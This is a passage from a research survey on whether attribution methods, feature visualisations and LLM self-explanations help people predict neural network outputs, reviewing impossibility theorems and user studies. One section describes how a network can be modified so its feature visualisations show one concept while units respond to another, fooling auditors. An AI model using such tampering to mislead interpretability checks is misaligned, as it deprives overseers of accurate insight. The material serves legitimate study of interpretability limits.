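sensitivity = the lowest value of h(Φ(f)) over all models f that fit the alternative

Sensitivity and specificity are both worst cases over the models in the class, so a reader's rule scores well only if it works on every model. A reader who ignores the attribution and answers "falls" with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. A useful attribution should let the reader get a sum above 1.

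### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on some baseline inputs X, such as the training data or an all-black image:

Σⱼ Φⱼ(f, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

It is *linear* if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it:

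if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), then Φⱼ(f, x) = Φ(fⱼ, xⱼ)

Many researchers regard these properties as a mark of quality. Integrated gradients, which Prasad and colleagues used to score words, has both, although completeness requires the network to be smooth enough. So does SHAP, a method that borrows a rule for dividing winnings among players from game theory. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep their real values and baseline inputs supply the rest. SHAP then scores feature j by how much adding it changes v, averaged over all sets S of the other features:

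SHAPⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

If a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, and the baseline is 0, then v is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature gets a score of ½, and the scores add up to the model's output of 1.

### Different models with the same attribution

This problem occurs even with a single input feature z, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Each model in the table is linear between the points shown, and its last segment continues in a straight line past z = 1.

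| Model | Output at z = 0 | at z = 0.5 | at z = 1 | Attribution | Output at z = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Model A is f(z) = z. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at z = 0 to 2 at z = ½, then falls in a straight line to 1 at z = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline, z = 0, and 1 at the input, z = 1, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the slope between the two points, which for model B is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1. But if z drops slightly from 1, A's output falls and B's rises. An applicant who wanted a higher output should therefore raise z under model A and lower it under model B, but couldn't tell which model was in use from the attribution and the output, because both are 1 for each model.

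Model C also has the same attribution, but small changes to z don't affect its output. Model D's attribution is zero, although its output responds to z twice as strongly as A's. People do read zero scores as a sign that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 paper in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values (SHAP's scores) close to zero that some eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

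### The theorem

For any complete and linear method and any rule h, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This is no better than ignoring the attribution. In the example, suppose a reader who sees a score of 1 answers "falls" with probability q. Then specificity is at most 1 − q because of model A, and sensitivity is at most q because of model B.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. The example meets this condition because the baseline of 0 is far from 1. The theorem also assumes that the class of models includes networks that behave as either hypothesis describes inside the neighbourhood and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition because they can reproduce any function made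 of straight-line pieces.

The proof constructs a model like B for any behaviour near the input x and any target score φ. The model ignores every feature except j, so by linearity and completeness the score of feature j equals f(x) minus the average output on the baseline. The proof then attaches a straight line outside the neighbourhood of x and adjusts its slope. This changes the average on the baseline but not the model's behaviour near x, so some slope gives a score of exactly φ. A model that rises near x and one that falls near x can therefore always have the same score for feature j.

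### How much the worst case matters

The example would not work if the class contained only straight lines, because a score of 1 would then mean a slope of 1, and the reader could predict every output from the score and the output at x. The theorem thus applies to readers who cannot rule out complicated models.

The theorem also doesn't show how often attributions mislead. If 95 of every 100 trained networks with a score of 1 behaved like A near the input and five behaved like B, a reader who always answered "rises" would be right 95% of the time, but the worst-case sensitivity would still be zero. That reader would be relying on which networks training tends to produce, which the theorem makes no assumptions about.

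Bilodeau and colleagues try to show that failures are also common on average, using the curves f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is positive when a > 1/n. If x has mean 0 and xⁿ has mean m under the baseline distribution, the attribution is positive only when a > 1/(1 − m). For m between ½ and 1, the slope and the attribution have opposite signs in at least 28% of draws.

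Their statement of this result omits the condition that the baseline has a mean of 0, but the calculation uses this condition and the result fails without it. With n = 2 and the baseline fixed at 0.8, for example, the signs disagree in only about 2% of draws. How often attributions mislead therefore depends heavily on the baseline, even for this simple class.

Very small changes are another exception, but only for some methods. The plain gradient, which is the slope of the output at x, distinguishes A (slope 1) from B (slope −2). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to tell whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. They prove that complete and linear methods still fail at this, because their scores depend on outputs at a baseline that may be far from x. But the gradient can mislead about larger changes. Someone who extended B's slope from z = 1 back to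 z = 0 would predict an output of 3, when the real output is 0.

### Tests on trained networks

To see whether ordinary training avoids the bad cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five contained tabular data, such as credit approvals, and three contained small images, such as handwritten digits. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the network on 20 versions of the input. They used these runs to determine whether raising the feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried 40 thresholds on the attribution to see how well a threshold could predict the two answers.

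SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient and two related methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, the method from the film-review example, because LIME is not complete and linear.

The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it sounds, because each "feature" was a single pixel. People normally use a saliency map to learn which region of a picture matters, and changing one pixel by a tenth of its range may barely affect the output. The results on tabular data are better evidence, but the predictor there was a fixed threshold on one number. A person who knew something about credit or wine might have used the same scores differently.

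Neither these tests nor the theorem covers guessing which label a network chose, the task in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

### Running the model instead

The researchers found the right answers in these tests by running each network 20 times per feature. For the tables, they computed SHAP by averaging over 100 baseline samples and 500 sets of features, which took up to 50,000 runs per input. For a table with ten features, 200 runs would have been enough to answer every question that the SHAP scores did not resolve.

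Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a method with a guarantee. Suppose that a model is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes more than L times as fast as its input. The user runs it at n random points within δ of the actual value and reports an effect as soon as any output exceeds the original. If the feature has no effect, this method never raises a false alarm. If the feature can raise the output by at least ε, the chance of detecting this is

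sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. If p features can change together, the fraction becomes 0.4 to the power p. Reaching 90% sensitivity then takes about 22,000 runs for 10 features (the paper rounds this to 20,000) and about 210 million for 20.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that random points can land near the output's peak on every side. If the peak is in a corner of the region, the range of values near it is halved for each feature, and ten features need about 22 million runs.

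Querying the model therefore works well when the user can name the inputs that matter and run the model on them. For example, a lender can rerun an application with a higher credit score, and someone who wonders whether a chatbot will recommend walking to a car wash 80 metres away can ask it.

It works badly when nobody knows which inputs matter. A model might behave normally except when a document contains a rare phrase, and testers who haven't thought of that phrase probably won't try it. The guarantee also requires a value for L, which the user may not have for a large network. Some people, such as most loan applicants, cannot run the model at all.

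In these cases an explanation could still help by suggesting which inputs to try. For example, a tester who learned that chatbots answer the car-wash question by distance would know to vary the distance. Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies to readers who rely on the attribution alone, so it doesn't rule out this use.

### What later work adds

The theorem leaves open whether other kinds of explanation do better. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative result to several of them, including the gradient. They start with the set of functions a reader considers possible. Learning the output at x₀ rules out functions with a different output there, and learning the explanation then rules out those with a different explanation. They call the explanation *informative* only if this second step lowers the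 set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit labels assigned by coin tosses.

This is a demanding standard. Knowing the gradient at one point rules out many differentiable functions, but the remaining ones can bend arbitrarily sharply just beyond that point, so as a group they can fit random labels as well as before. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and counterfactual explanations (nearby inputs with a different output) are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees.

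The result also qualifies the gradient's success with small changes. The gradient at one point doesn't show how sharply the model bends, so people can't tell from it alone how small a change must be for its predictions to hold.

According to the same paper, gradients become informative if the reader knows that the function has small slopes and bends gently, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. These results are for tabular data, and lower complexity need not mean better forecasts, since a reader may only want to know what happens at one particular input. But they suggest that an explanation of a single output should come with a statement of how far from the input it remains valid.

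Some researchers have responded by giving up the two properties. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method whose scores, by design, need not add up to the output, and cites the impossibility theorem as a reason. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this method, but that alone doesn't show that the method predicts anything. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) criticises the standard axioms on different grounds, arguing formally that methods that satisfy them tend to produce similar attributions.

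Another criticism, made in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, is that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and other methods give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical link to the target. A model can still use such a variable, for instance to cancel out noise in another one. In a linear model, several of these methods reflect the model's weights, so a score on a suppressor correctly indicates that changing it will change the output. The score would mislead someone using the model to learn about a disease, but not someone trying to predict the model's output.

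*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different result, about rankings of input features by importance. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once, because equally good models can rely on either of two correlated features. In a credit model, for example, income might rank above the ratio of debt to income in about half of all retrainings. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

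This is a warning for anyone who uses an explanation of one network to predict what the next version will do. It doesn't show that the ranking was wrong about the original network. The paper also misdescribes the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

### Images that excite a unit

All these results concern input features. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ask a similar question about the units inside an image network. A *feature visualisation* is a picture that an algorithm makes by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. If the picture looks like feathers, a researcher may conclude that the unit detects feathers.

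Geirhos and colleagues first show that someone with access to a network can make these pictures mislead. They add a small classifier E to the network, which outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for synthetic images. They then combine it with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts, to make a new unit A:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant. With k = 100, D = 5 and F = 8, a photograph (E = 1) gives B = 0 and C = 8, so A copies the feather unit. A synthetic image (E = 0) gives B = 5 and C = 0, so A copies the donut unit. The visualisation of A shows a donut, but A responds only to feathers when the input is a photograph.

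When they did this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an older image classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could swap the units' visualisations, and could make one show the Mona Lisa. In another network, ResNet-50, they added units that stay inactive on photographs and respond to the extreme activations that synthetic images cause. All 512 units in a layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

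Few developers would tamper with a network in this way, and the visualisations of the original feather and donut units remain accurate. But an outside auditor who relied on visualisations could miss the change, and tests on ordinary photographs would barely reveal it.

The researchers looked for a similar mismatch in untampered networks by comparing how Inception-V1 processes photographs and visualisations. For ten randomly chosen classes, they measured how similar each layer's activations were for visualisations and photographs of the same class. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Visualisations scored about 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, so a synthetic "cat" was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes were. Similarity rose only in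 the last third.

Unfamiliar images do not seem to explain this by themselves. When Geirhos and colleagues tried photographs from two other datasets, one of which contained only classes the network had never been trained on, the network still processed photographs of the same class much more alike. The check covers only the last-layer units of one network, and it measures how the network processes images, not whether people can use them to predict what it will do. Still, the result means that a researcher cannot assume the visualisation shows why the unit responds to photographs.

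### How little a maximum determines

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem about visualisations. The reader is given the exact inputs x_min and x_max at which a unit's activation is lowest and highest, along with the two activations, and must predict the activation f(x) on a new input. This is more information than a real visualisation would give.

A reader who always guesses halfway between a unit's minimum and maximum activation can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem implies that, for neural networks in general, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any strategy, there is another unit with the same minimum and maximum on which the strategy is wrong by at least half the range for some input. The reader can't even be sure whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

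Restricting the possible functions helps little. Suppose the reader knows that a unit computes a weighted sum of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, plus a constant, and that each input is between 0 and 1. The reader then learns that the activation has its minimum, 0, at (0, 1) and its maximum, 1, at (1, 0). The function could still be f = x₁ or f = 1 − x₂. At (1, 1), the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

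The answer becomes certain for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. Convex functions, which never bend downwards, remain unpredictable, but the guaranteed worst error falls to a quarter of the range. A reader who knows that a function changes slowly enough can sometimes tell whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

This is a worst-case result, as with attributions, and the worst case here covers inputs as well as functions. A strategy fails if it is badly wrong on even one possible image, and most possible images are noise that looks nothing like a photograph. A reader could therefore predict well on nearly all photographs and still fail. So the theorem is compatible with experiments in which people use visualisations to predict a unit's response better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues say that such people must be lucky in their units,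 because the same visualisations would lead them to wrong predictions for other units. They say it is an open question whether training tends to produce units for which visualisations are helpful.

They did find what they describe as preliminary evidence that simplicity matters. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people found a unit easier to interpret when the path from a photograph to its visualisation was straighter in its first steps (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.001). But straightness over the whole path showed no relationship with ease of interpretation (ρ = 0.02, p = 0.86).

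Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument also extends to the real inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which are the usual basis for feature descriptions. Two units can share their ten strongest examples and respond differently to all other inputs. A description based on those examples is therefore a guess about how the unit responds to other inputs, and it can only be tested on those inputs.

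### From input features to internal ones

The attribution theorem may also extend to internal features, though Bilodeau and colleagues do not prove this. Researchers can split a network at some layer, treat the features there as the inputs to the remaining layers, and use integrated gradients to score how much each one contributed to the output. If the remaining layers could be any rich function, the theorem's construction would seem to work here too, so a feature could have a large positive score even though raising its activation slightly would lower the output. This extension would be weaker in practice, because a researcher who can read a network's internal activations usually has the weights of the later layers too, and so knows much more than the reader in the theorem.

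That researcher can also change the feature's activation and run the rest of the network to see how the output changes. This is repeated querying applied to an internal layer, and it has the same limits. It directly shows the effect of changing one feature on one input, but a network with 50,000 features has far too many combinations to try.

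## Experiments in which people predict a model's output

The proofs show that an explanation can leave some reader unable to predict some network, but not how often this happens with networks trained for ordinary tasks or with readers who have knowledge of their own. To find out, researchers show people explanations and count their correct predictions.

### How the standard test works

Hase and Bansal designed a test that several later experimenters copied or criticised. In its forward version, each person goes through four steps:

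1. Study 16 inputs with their true labels and the network's outputs, but no explanations.
2. Predict the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the inputs from step 2 again, with the explanations out of sight.

The gain is the difference in accuracy between steps 2 and 4.

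In the counterfactual version, people see an input, its true label and the model's output, then predict the model's output for an edited copy of that input. They do this in two rounds, and see the explanation only in the second. They have no separate examples to study.

Both versions are designed so that the explanation doesn't reveal the answer. In the forward test as Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim first proposed it, a person would see an input with its explanation and then predict the output. But many explanations reveal the output. The LIME explanations in this experiment included it, so anyone who could read them while predicting would have known the answer. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, a method whose explanation contains only the predicted label. People would score perfectly with it but learn nothing about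 the network. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs that had been explained to them.

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts from each of two datasets without help. They then saw how much each concept in a text had contributed to each class, and predicted the model's output for that text. They could probably have predicted many outputs correctly by checking which class had the larger contributions.

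The researchers also chose texts for that test so that the models classified 80% to 90% of them correctly. Someone who classified every text correctly and assumed that the model agreed would have scored 80% to 90% without learning anything about the model. An explanation could raise a person's score just by making them read the text more carefully.

Hase and Bansal tested people on equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so anyone who assumed that the model was always right would score only 50%. They also balanced the two labels, so always giving the same label would score no better. In the counterfactual version, half of the edits changed the model's output, so assuming that the output would stay the same did not help either.

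A balanced test contains a much higher proportion of errors than an accurate network makes in use, which can inflate the measured gain from explanations. For example, Yang and colleagues' saliency maps would raise the accuracy of people's predictions by about 5.5 points on a balanced test, but would slightly worsen their predictions of a network that is right 95% of the time.

### Text and tables

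Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews, and another used a person's details to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights to words or variables. Anchor gave a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits to the input that ended with the opposite output. Prototype showed a similar training case, and Composite combined the other four.

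The Prototype explanations came from a network built to supply them. It turns an input x into a list of numbers g(x), and scores each class c by how close that list is to the nearest of the class's stored prototypes pₖ:

score of c = maxₖ exp(−‖g(x) − pₖ‖²)

The explanation shows the nearest prototype and the parts of the input that mattered most for the match.

Before they saw explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on incomes (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1) and by 1.0 point on reviews. Prototype raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual version (1.0 to 18.1) and lowered it by 2.6 points in the forward version, where the interval included zero. None of the other methods had a clear effect.

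These two gains are weak evidence. The researchers split the same predictions by type of data and again by type of test, which gave 20 estimates, and about one in 20 would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The results also don't exclude the possibility that the other methods help. For example, Composite's gain on reviews was 3.8 points, give or take 11.

The students' ratings of the explanations predicted these gains poorly. LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets, and it did help on the income data. But Composite had the second-highest rating on the income data, 5.1 out of 7, and a gain of only 0.3 points. Prototype had the lowest rating on that data (4.2), although it was the only method with a clear gain in the counterfactual version.

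None of the methods reliably helped people predict the effect of one edit. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but labelled the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. After seeing an explanation, people predicted the new label correctly only 7 times out of 13. Anchor's condition for the positive label was the word "bittersweet", which doesn't help with a sentence that lacks the word. LIME gave five words weights smaller than 0.04 against a baseline of 0.91, so a reader would have expected changing them to make no difference. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish what is enough to produce an output from what the output depends on.

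Some students found it hard to remember the explained examples during the test, and 16 examples may be too few to learn from. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people more practice. Their 173 participants, recruited on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify only about 60% of these reviews correctly, so they have little prior knowledge to rely on. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT. They were right 87.8% and 89.8% of the time, respectively.

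Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. For each review, they first guessed the model's label, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident in that label, without changing what the review said about the stay. The model's output updated as they typed. In training, they also saw highlights on the words that mattered most. They made about 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

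None of the explanations made the participants significantly better at guessing the label. For the logistic regression, the highlights showed the model's own weights, yet accuracy was 54.5% with them and 53.1% without. The table gives the results for BERT. The last two groups saw weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and the last group also saw the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

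| Explanation in training | Labels guessed correctly | Fall in BERT's confidence (test reviews) | BERT's label reversed (test reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Weights from the linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same weights and the word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

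The group with the word lists could not guess BERT's labels, but they were much better than the others at changing the labels, even after the lists were removed. A reader can lower the model's confidence by knowing a few words and which way each one pushes the prediction, whereas guessing a label requires weighing every cue in a review. The participants also saw BERT's response to each edit during the test, so the lists may have helped by suggesting which edits to try.

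People did use the highlights. Between 32% and 49% of their edits fell on the most highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% if they had chosen words at random. The group that saw LIME followed its highlights most closely and lowered BERT's confidence least.

Arora and colleagues report that the logistic regression's weights helped people lower the model's confidence by a further 3 points on test reviews, and call this significant. But the interval from their regression analysis of the results, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero, so this result is less certain than the one for the word lists.

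### Images

The largest gains come from experiments with image classifiers. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk for a modified version of the test. They assigned each person to one condition, because people who answer the same questions first without explanations and then with them may improve through practice. They left out the true labels, which people need only to judge whether the network is right. During the test, people could look back at the training images but not the explanations.

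Each person completed three rounds of five training images and seven test images. Six groups each saw maps from a different attribution method, and another group saw no maps. A control group saw maps that ignored the network and marked whatever stood out in the picture. If these maps had helped, it would have been because people pay closer attention when a picture comes with a map.

Each of the three tasks had about 240 people after screening. In the first, the network separated huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass, and it misclassified half of the images used. In the second, a network separated two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. In the third, ResNet-50 had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and it again misclassified half of the images used.

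Colin and colleagues score each method by dividing its group's accuracy by that of the group without maps. The table instead gives each group's accuracy, averaged over the three rounds, so that readers can see the gain in percentage points.

| Maps in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
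| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

Grad-CAM, which marks the broad regions that raise the network's score for a label, added 21 points on huskies and wolves, the biggest gain in any of these experiments. SmoothGrad also gave a significant gain on that task, as did occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score falls. On leaves, only SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the plain gradient gave significant gains, of 8 to 10 points. No method helped with foxes.

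The pattern makes sense for huskies and wolves. When a map highlights the snow rather than the animal, it reveals a simple rule that people can apply to any new picture. A map that highlights a fox's ear may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether pointed, large or dark ears count towards "red fox".

Colin and colleagues examined three possible reasons why the maps failed on foxes. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels that each map marked as most important and recording how far the network's score fell. Faithfulness didn't explain the failure, and the most faithful methods were among the least useful on the other two tasks. Complexity, measured by the size of the compressed map, was linked to usefulness on huskies and wolves but didn't explain the failure on foxes either. The third factor, how alike the marked regions of the two classes looked, did match the results, with the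 maps helping less when the regions were more alike.

This last finding is a plausible hypothesis rather than a firm result, because there were only three tasks and they also differed in other ways. The researchers chose the two kinds of fox because the network confused them so often, and its mistakes may follow no simple rule that an explanation could convey.

### Explanations of wrong answers

People can also find an explanation convincing when the answer it supports is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, using photographs of birds and everyday objects. They compared Grad-CAM; BagNet, which makes a heatmap of the evidence for each class; and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of the picture to image patches from the training data.

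In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 66% to 76% of the network's correct predictions about birds, but also 54% (ProtoPNet) to 67% (Grad-CAM) of its wrong ones.

This experiment had no group that judged predictions without explanations, so it couldn't show that explanations increase trust in wrong answers, although others have cited it as evidence of that. It compared acceptance with the 50% expected from guessing, but people may accept most of a computer's answers with or without an explanation. The result does show that these explanations were not enough to make people reject most of the errors.

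In another task, closer to a test of prediction, participants saw explanations for four possible labels, without the labels' names, and tried to pick the label that the network had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM explanations for images of birds, participants were right 69% of the time when the network's answer was correct and 54% when it was wrong.

BagNet's results are more revealing because its heatmaps fully determine its prediction. The network adds up the values in each class's heatmap and chooses the class with the largest total, so people only had to pick the heatmap with the most red. Their accuracy on birds was 50% when the network was right and 30% when it was wrong. The heatmaps for the top few classes look nearly the same, and people can't add up shades of red by eye.

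Participants also judged similarity differently from the prototype networks. Their ratings of how well a patch matched the picture had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. Someone who sees no resemblance where the network gives a high similarity score will have trouble applying its reasoning to a new picture.

Even so, participants wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses.

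### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answers in words, which people find easier to read than a heatmap. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 university students with good English volunteered to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. They saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question. They then guessed GPT-4's answer to the altered version and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Later they repeated the task, this time also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

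In one example, GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The altered question was whether they could replace the pins if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. GPT-4's explanation mentioned the Oscars' shape and weight, but also that bowling would damage them and that they serve a different purpose. A reader could use the explanation to argue for either answer.

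The researchers prepared seven kinds of altered question, three written freely by language models and four made by a fixed recipe. Average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

| How the question was altered | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
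| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| A condition reversed ("If there were no…") | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| A word replaced ("car" by "sports car") | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| A quantity changed ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% | +2 |

The researchers call the improvement consistent, but the overall gain of two points is too small to distinguish from chance. If each round had 700 independent answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points. Practice could also explain the gain, because the same people saw the same questions twice in a fixed order.

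The rise in confidence is far larger. If a rating of 1 means 50% sure and 5 means certain, average confidence rises from about 78% to 92%, and the Brier score gets worse, from about 0.26 to 0.32. Part of the rise may come from the instructions, which described the explanation as the robot's reasoning about the altered question. Participants who believed this had good reason to feel sure, but the explanation in the on-screen example was about the original question.

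Their comments help show how this happened. When an explanation named a criterion that also applied to the altered question, people used it and tended to be right. Sometimes a vivid detail led them away from a correct first guess. One participant noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted that it would call police officers' work dangerous.

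The researchers also had language models make the same predictions. On the questions both answered, the models gave the same yes-or-no answer as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Two predictors who answered at random would agree about half the time, so the models' results here are a poor substitute for people's.

Newer models write out a long reasoning text before they answer, and readers might hope to predict a model's output by reading it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text affect later ones. They took texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, the model had depended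 on the deleted one.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a sentence written by a model, four earlier sentences, and the sentence the model wrote instead when one of the earlier ones was deleted. Participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose deletion had caused the change. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

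One problem asked how many metres James runs in a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though a reader might well choose the earlier sentence that gave the 60-metre figure.

The test gives little evidence about final answers, because the models solved all of these problems correctly and a different next sentence need not lead to a different answer. The researchers also picked only questions in which exactly one of the four sentences mattered. Still, the results are a reason for caution about predicting what a reasoning model will do by trying to identify which of its steps it relied on.

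### Why explanations may fail to help

A gain near zero may mean that the explanation contains nothing useful, that readers cannot use what it contains, or that the questions are so easy or so hard that no explanation could change the score. A before-and-after test gives the same result in each case, so experimenters need further comparisons to identify the cause.

Experimenters can build the explained model themselves, so that they know the correct explanation and can damage it on purpose. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, with 200 participants and hypotheses registered in advance. They made artificial line charts and a simulated AI that sorted the charts into two classes according to a pattern in one stretch of each chart. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly mattered, and it overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%,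 depending on the participant's group. Participants predicted the class for 20 charts with feedback and then for 20 without.

People predicted less accurately when the heatmaps had 70% or 55% overlap than when they had 100%. The result for 85% was inconclusive, and predictions did not get worse from 70% to 55%. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants predicted well above chance, so the rest could not use a correct explanation. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't measure how much heatmaps help.

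Experimenters can also check how much information an explanation contains by giving it to a program. Arora and colleagues' linear model, which imitates BERT, agreed with it on 88.2% of new reviews, while the people who saw the model's weights guessed 60.5% of BERT's labels. The weights contained enough information to predict BERT's labels more accurately than people did, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, who saw weights only for the words in the training reviews. BagNet's heatmaps are a clearer example because a program that added up the values in each one would choose the right heatmap every time.

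When predictions fail because of the reader, the cause may be the number of things they have to combine. Arora and colleagues cite a study of house prices in which people could predict a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight. Memory, lack of time or carelessness may also be the cause. *Rules or Weights?* fits a simulation of human thinking to each participant's 40 forward predictions, with separate settings for how easily the person recalls examples, how much they mind spending time, and how noisy their choices are. If such a simulation is accurate, it can suggest whether a shorter explanation or a reminder would help more.

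People's accuracy without explanations shows how much room there is for explanations to improve it. In the GPT-4 study, people correctly predicted 82% of the answers without explanations when only a quantity had changed, mostly by assuming that the model would repeat its earlier answer, so explanations could add at most 18 points. When a condition was reversed, they scored 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the explanations seldom addressed the new condition.

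Experimenters can check that a test is able to detect a gain by including a task on which explanations should help. The huskies and wolves served as this check for Colin and colleagues, because the network's reliance on the background was already known. Maps helped a great deal on that task, and people who saw no maps scored only 60% on the foxes, which left room for improvement. An insensitive test is therefore unlikely to explain why maps failed on the foxes. The maps may have lacked the necessary information, or people may have missed it. Telling another group in words which feature of the ear or snout mattered would have helped to decide between these two possibilities.

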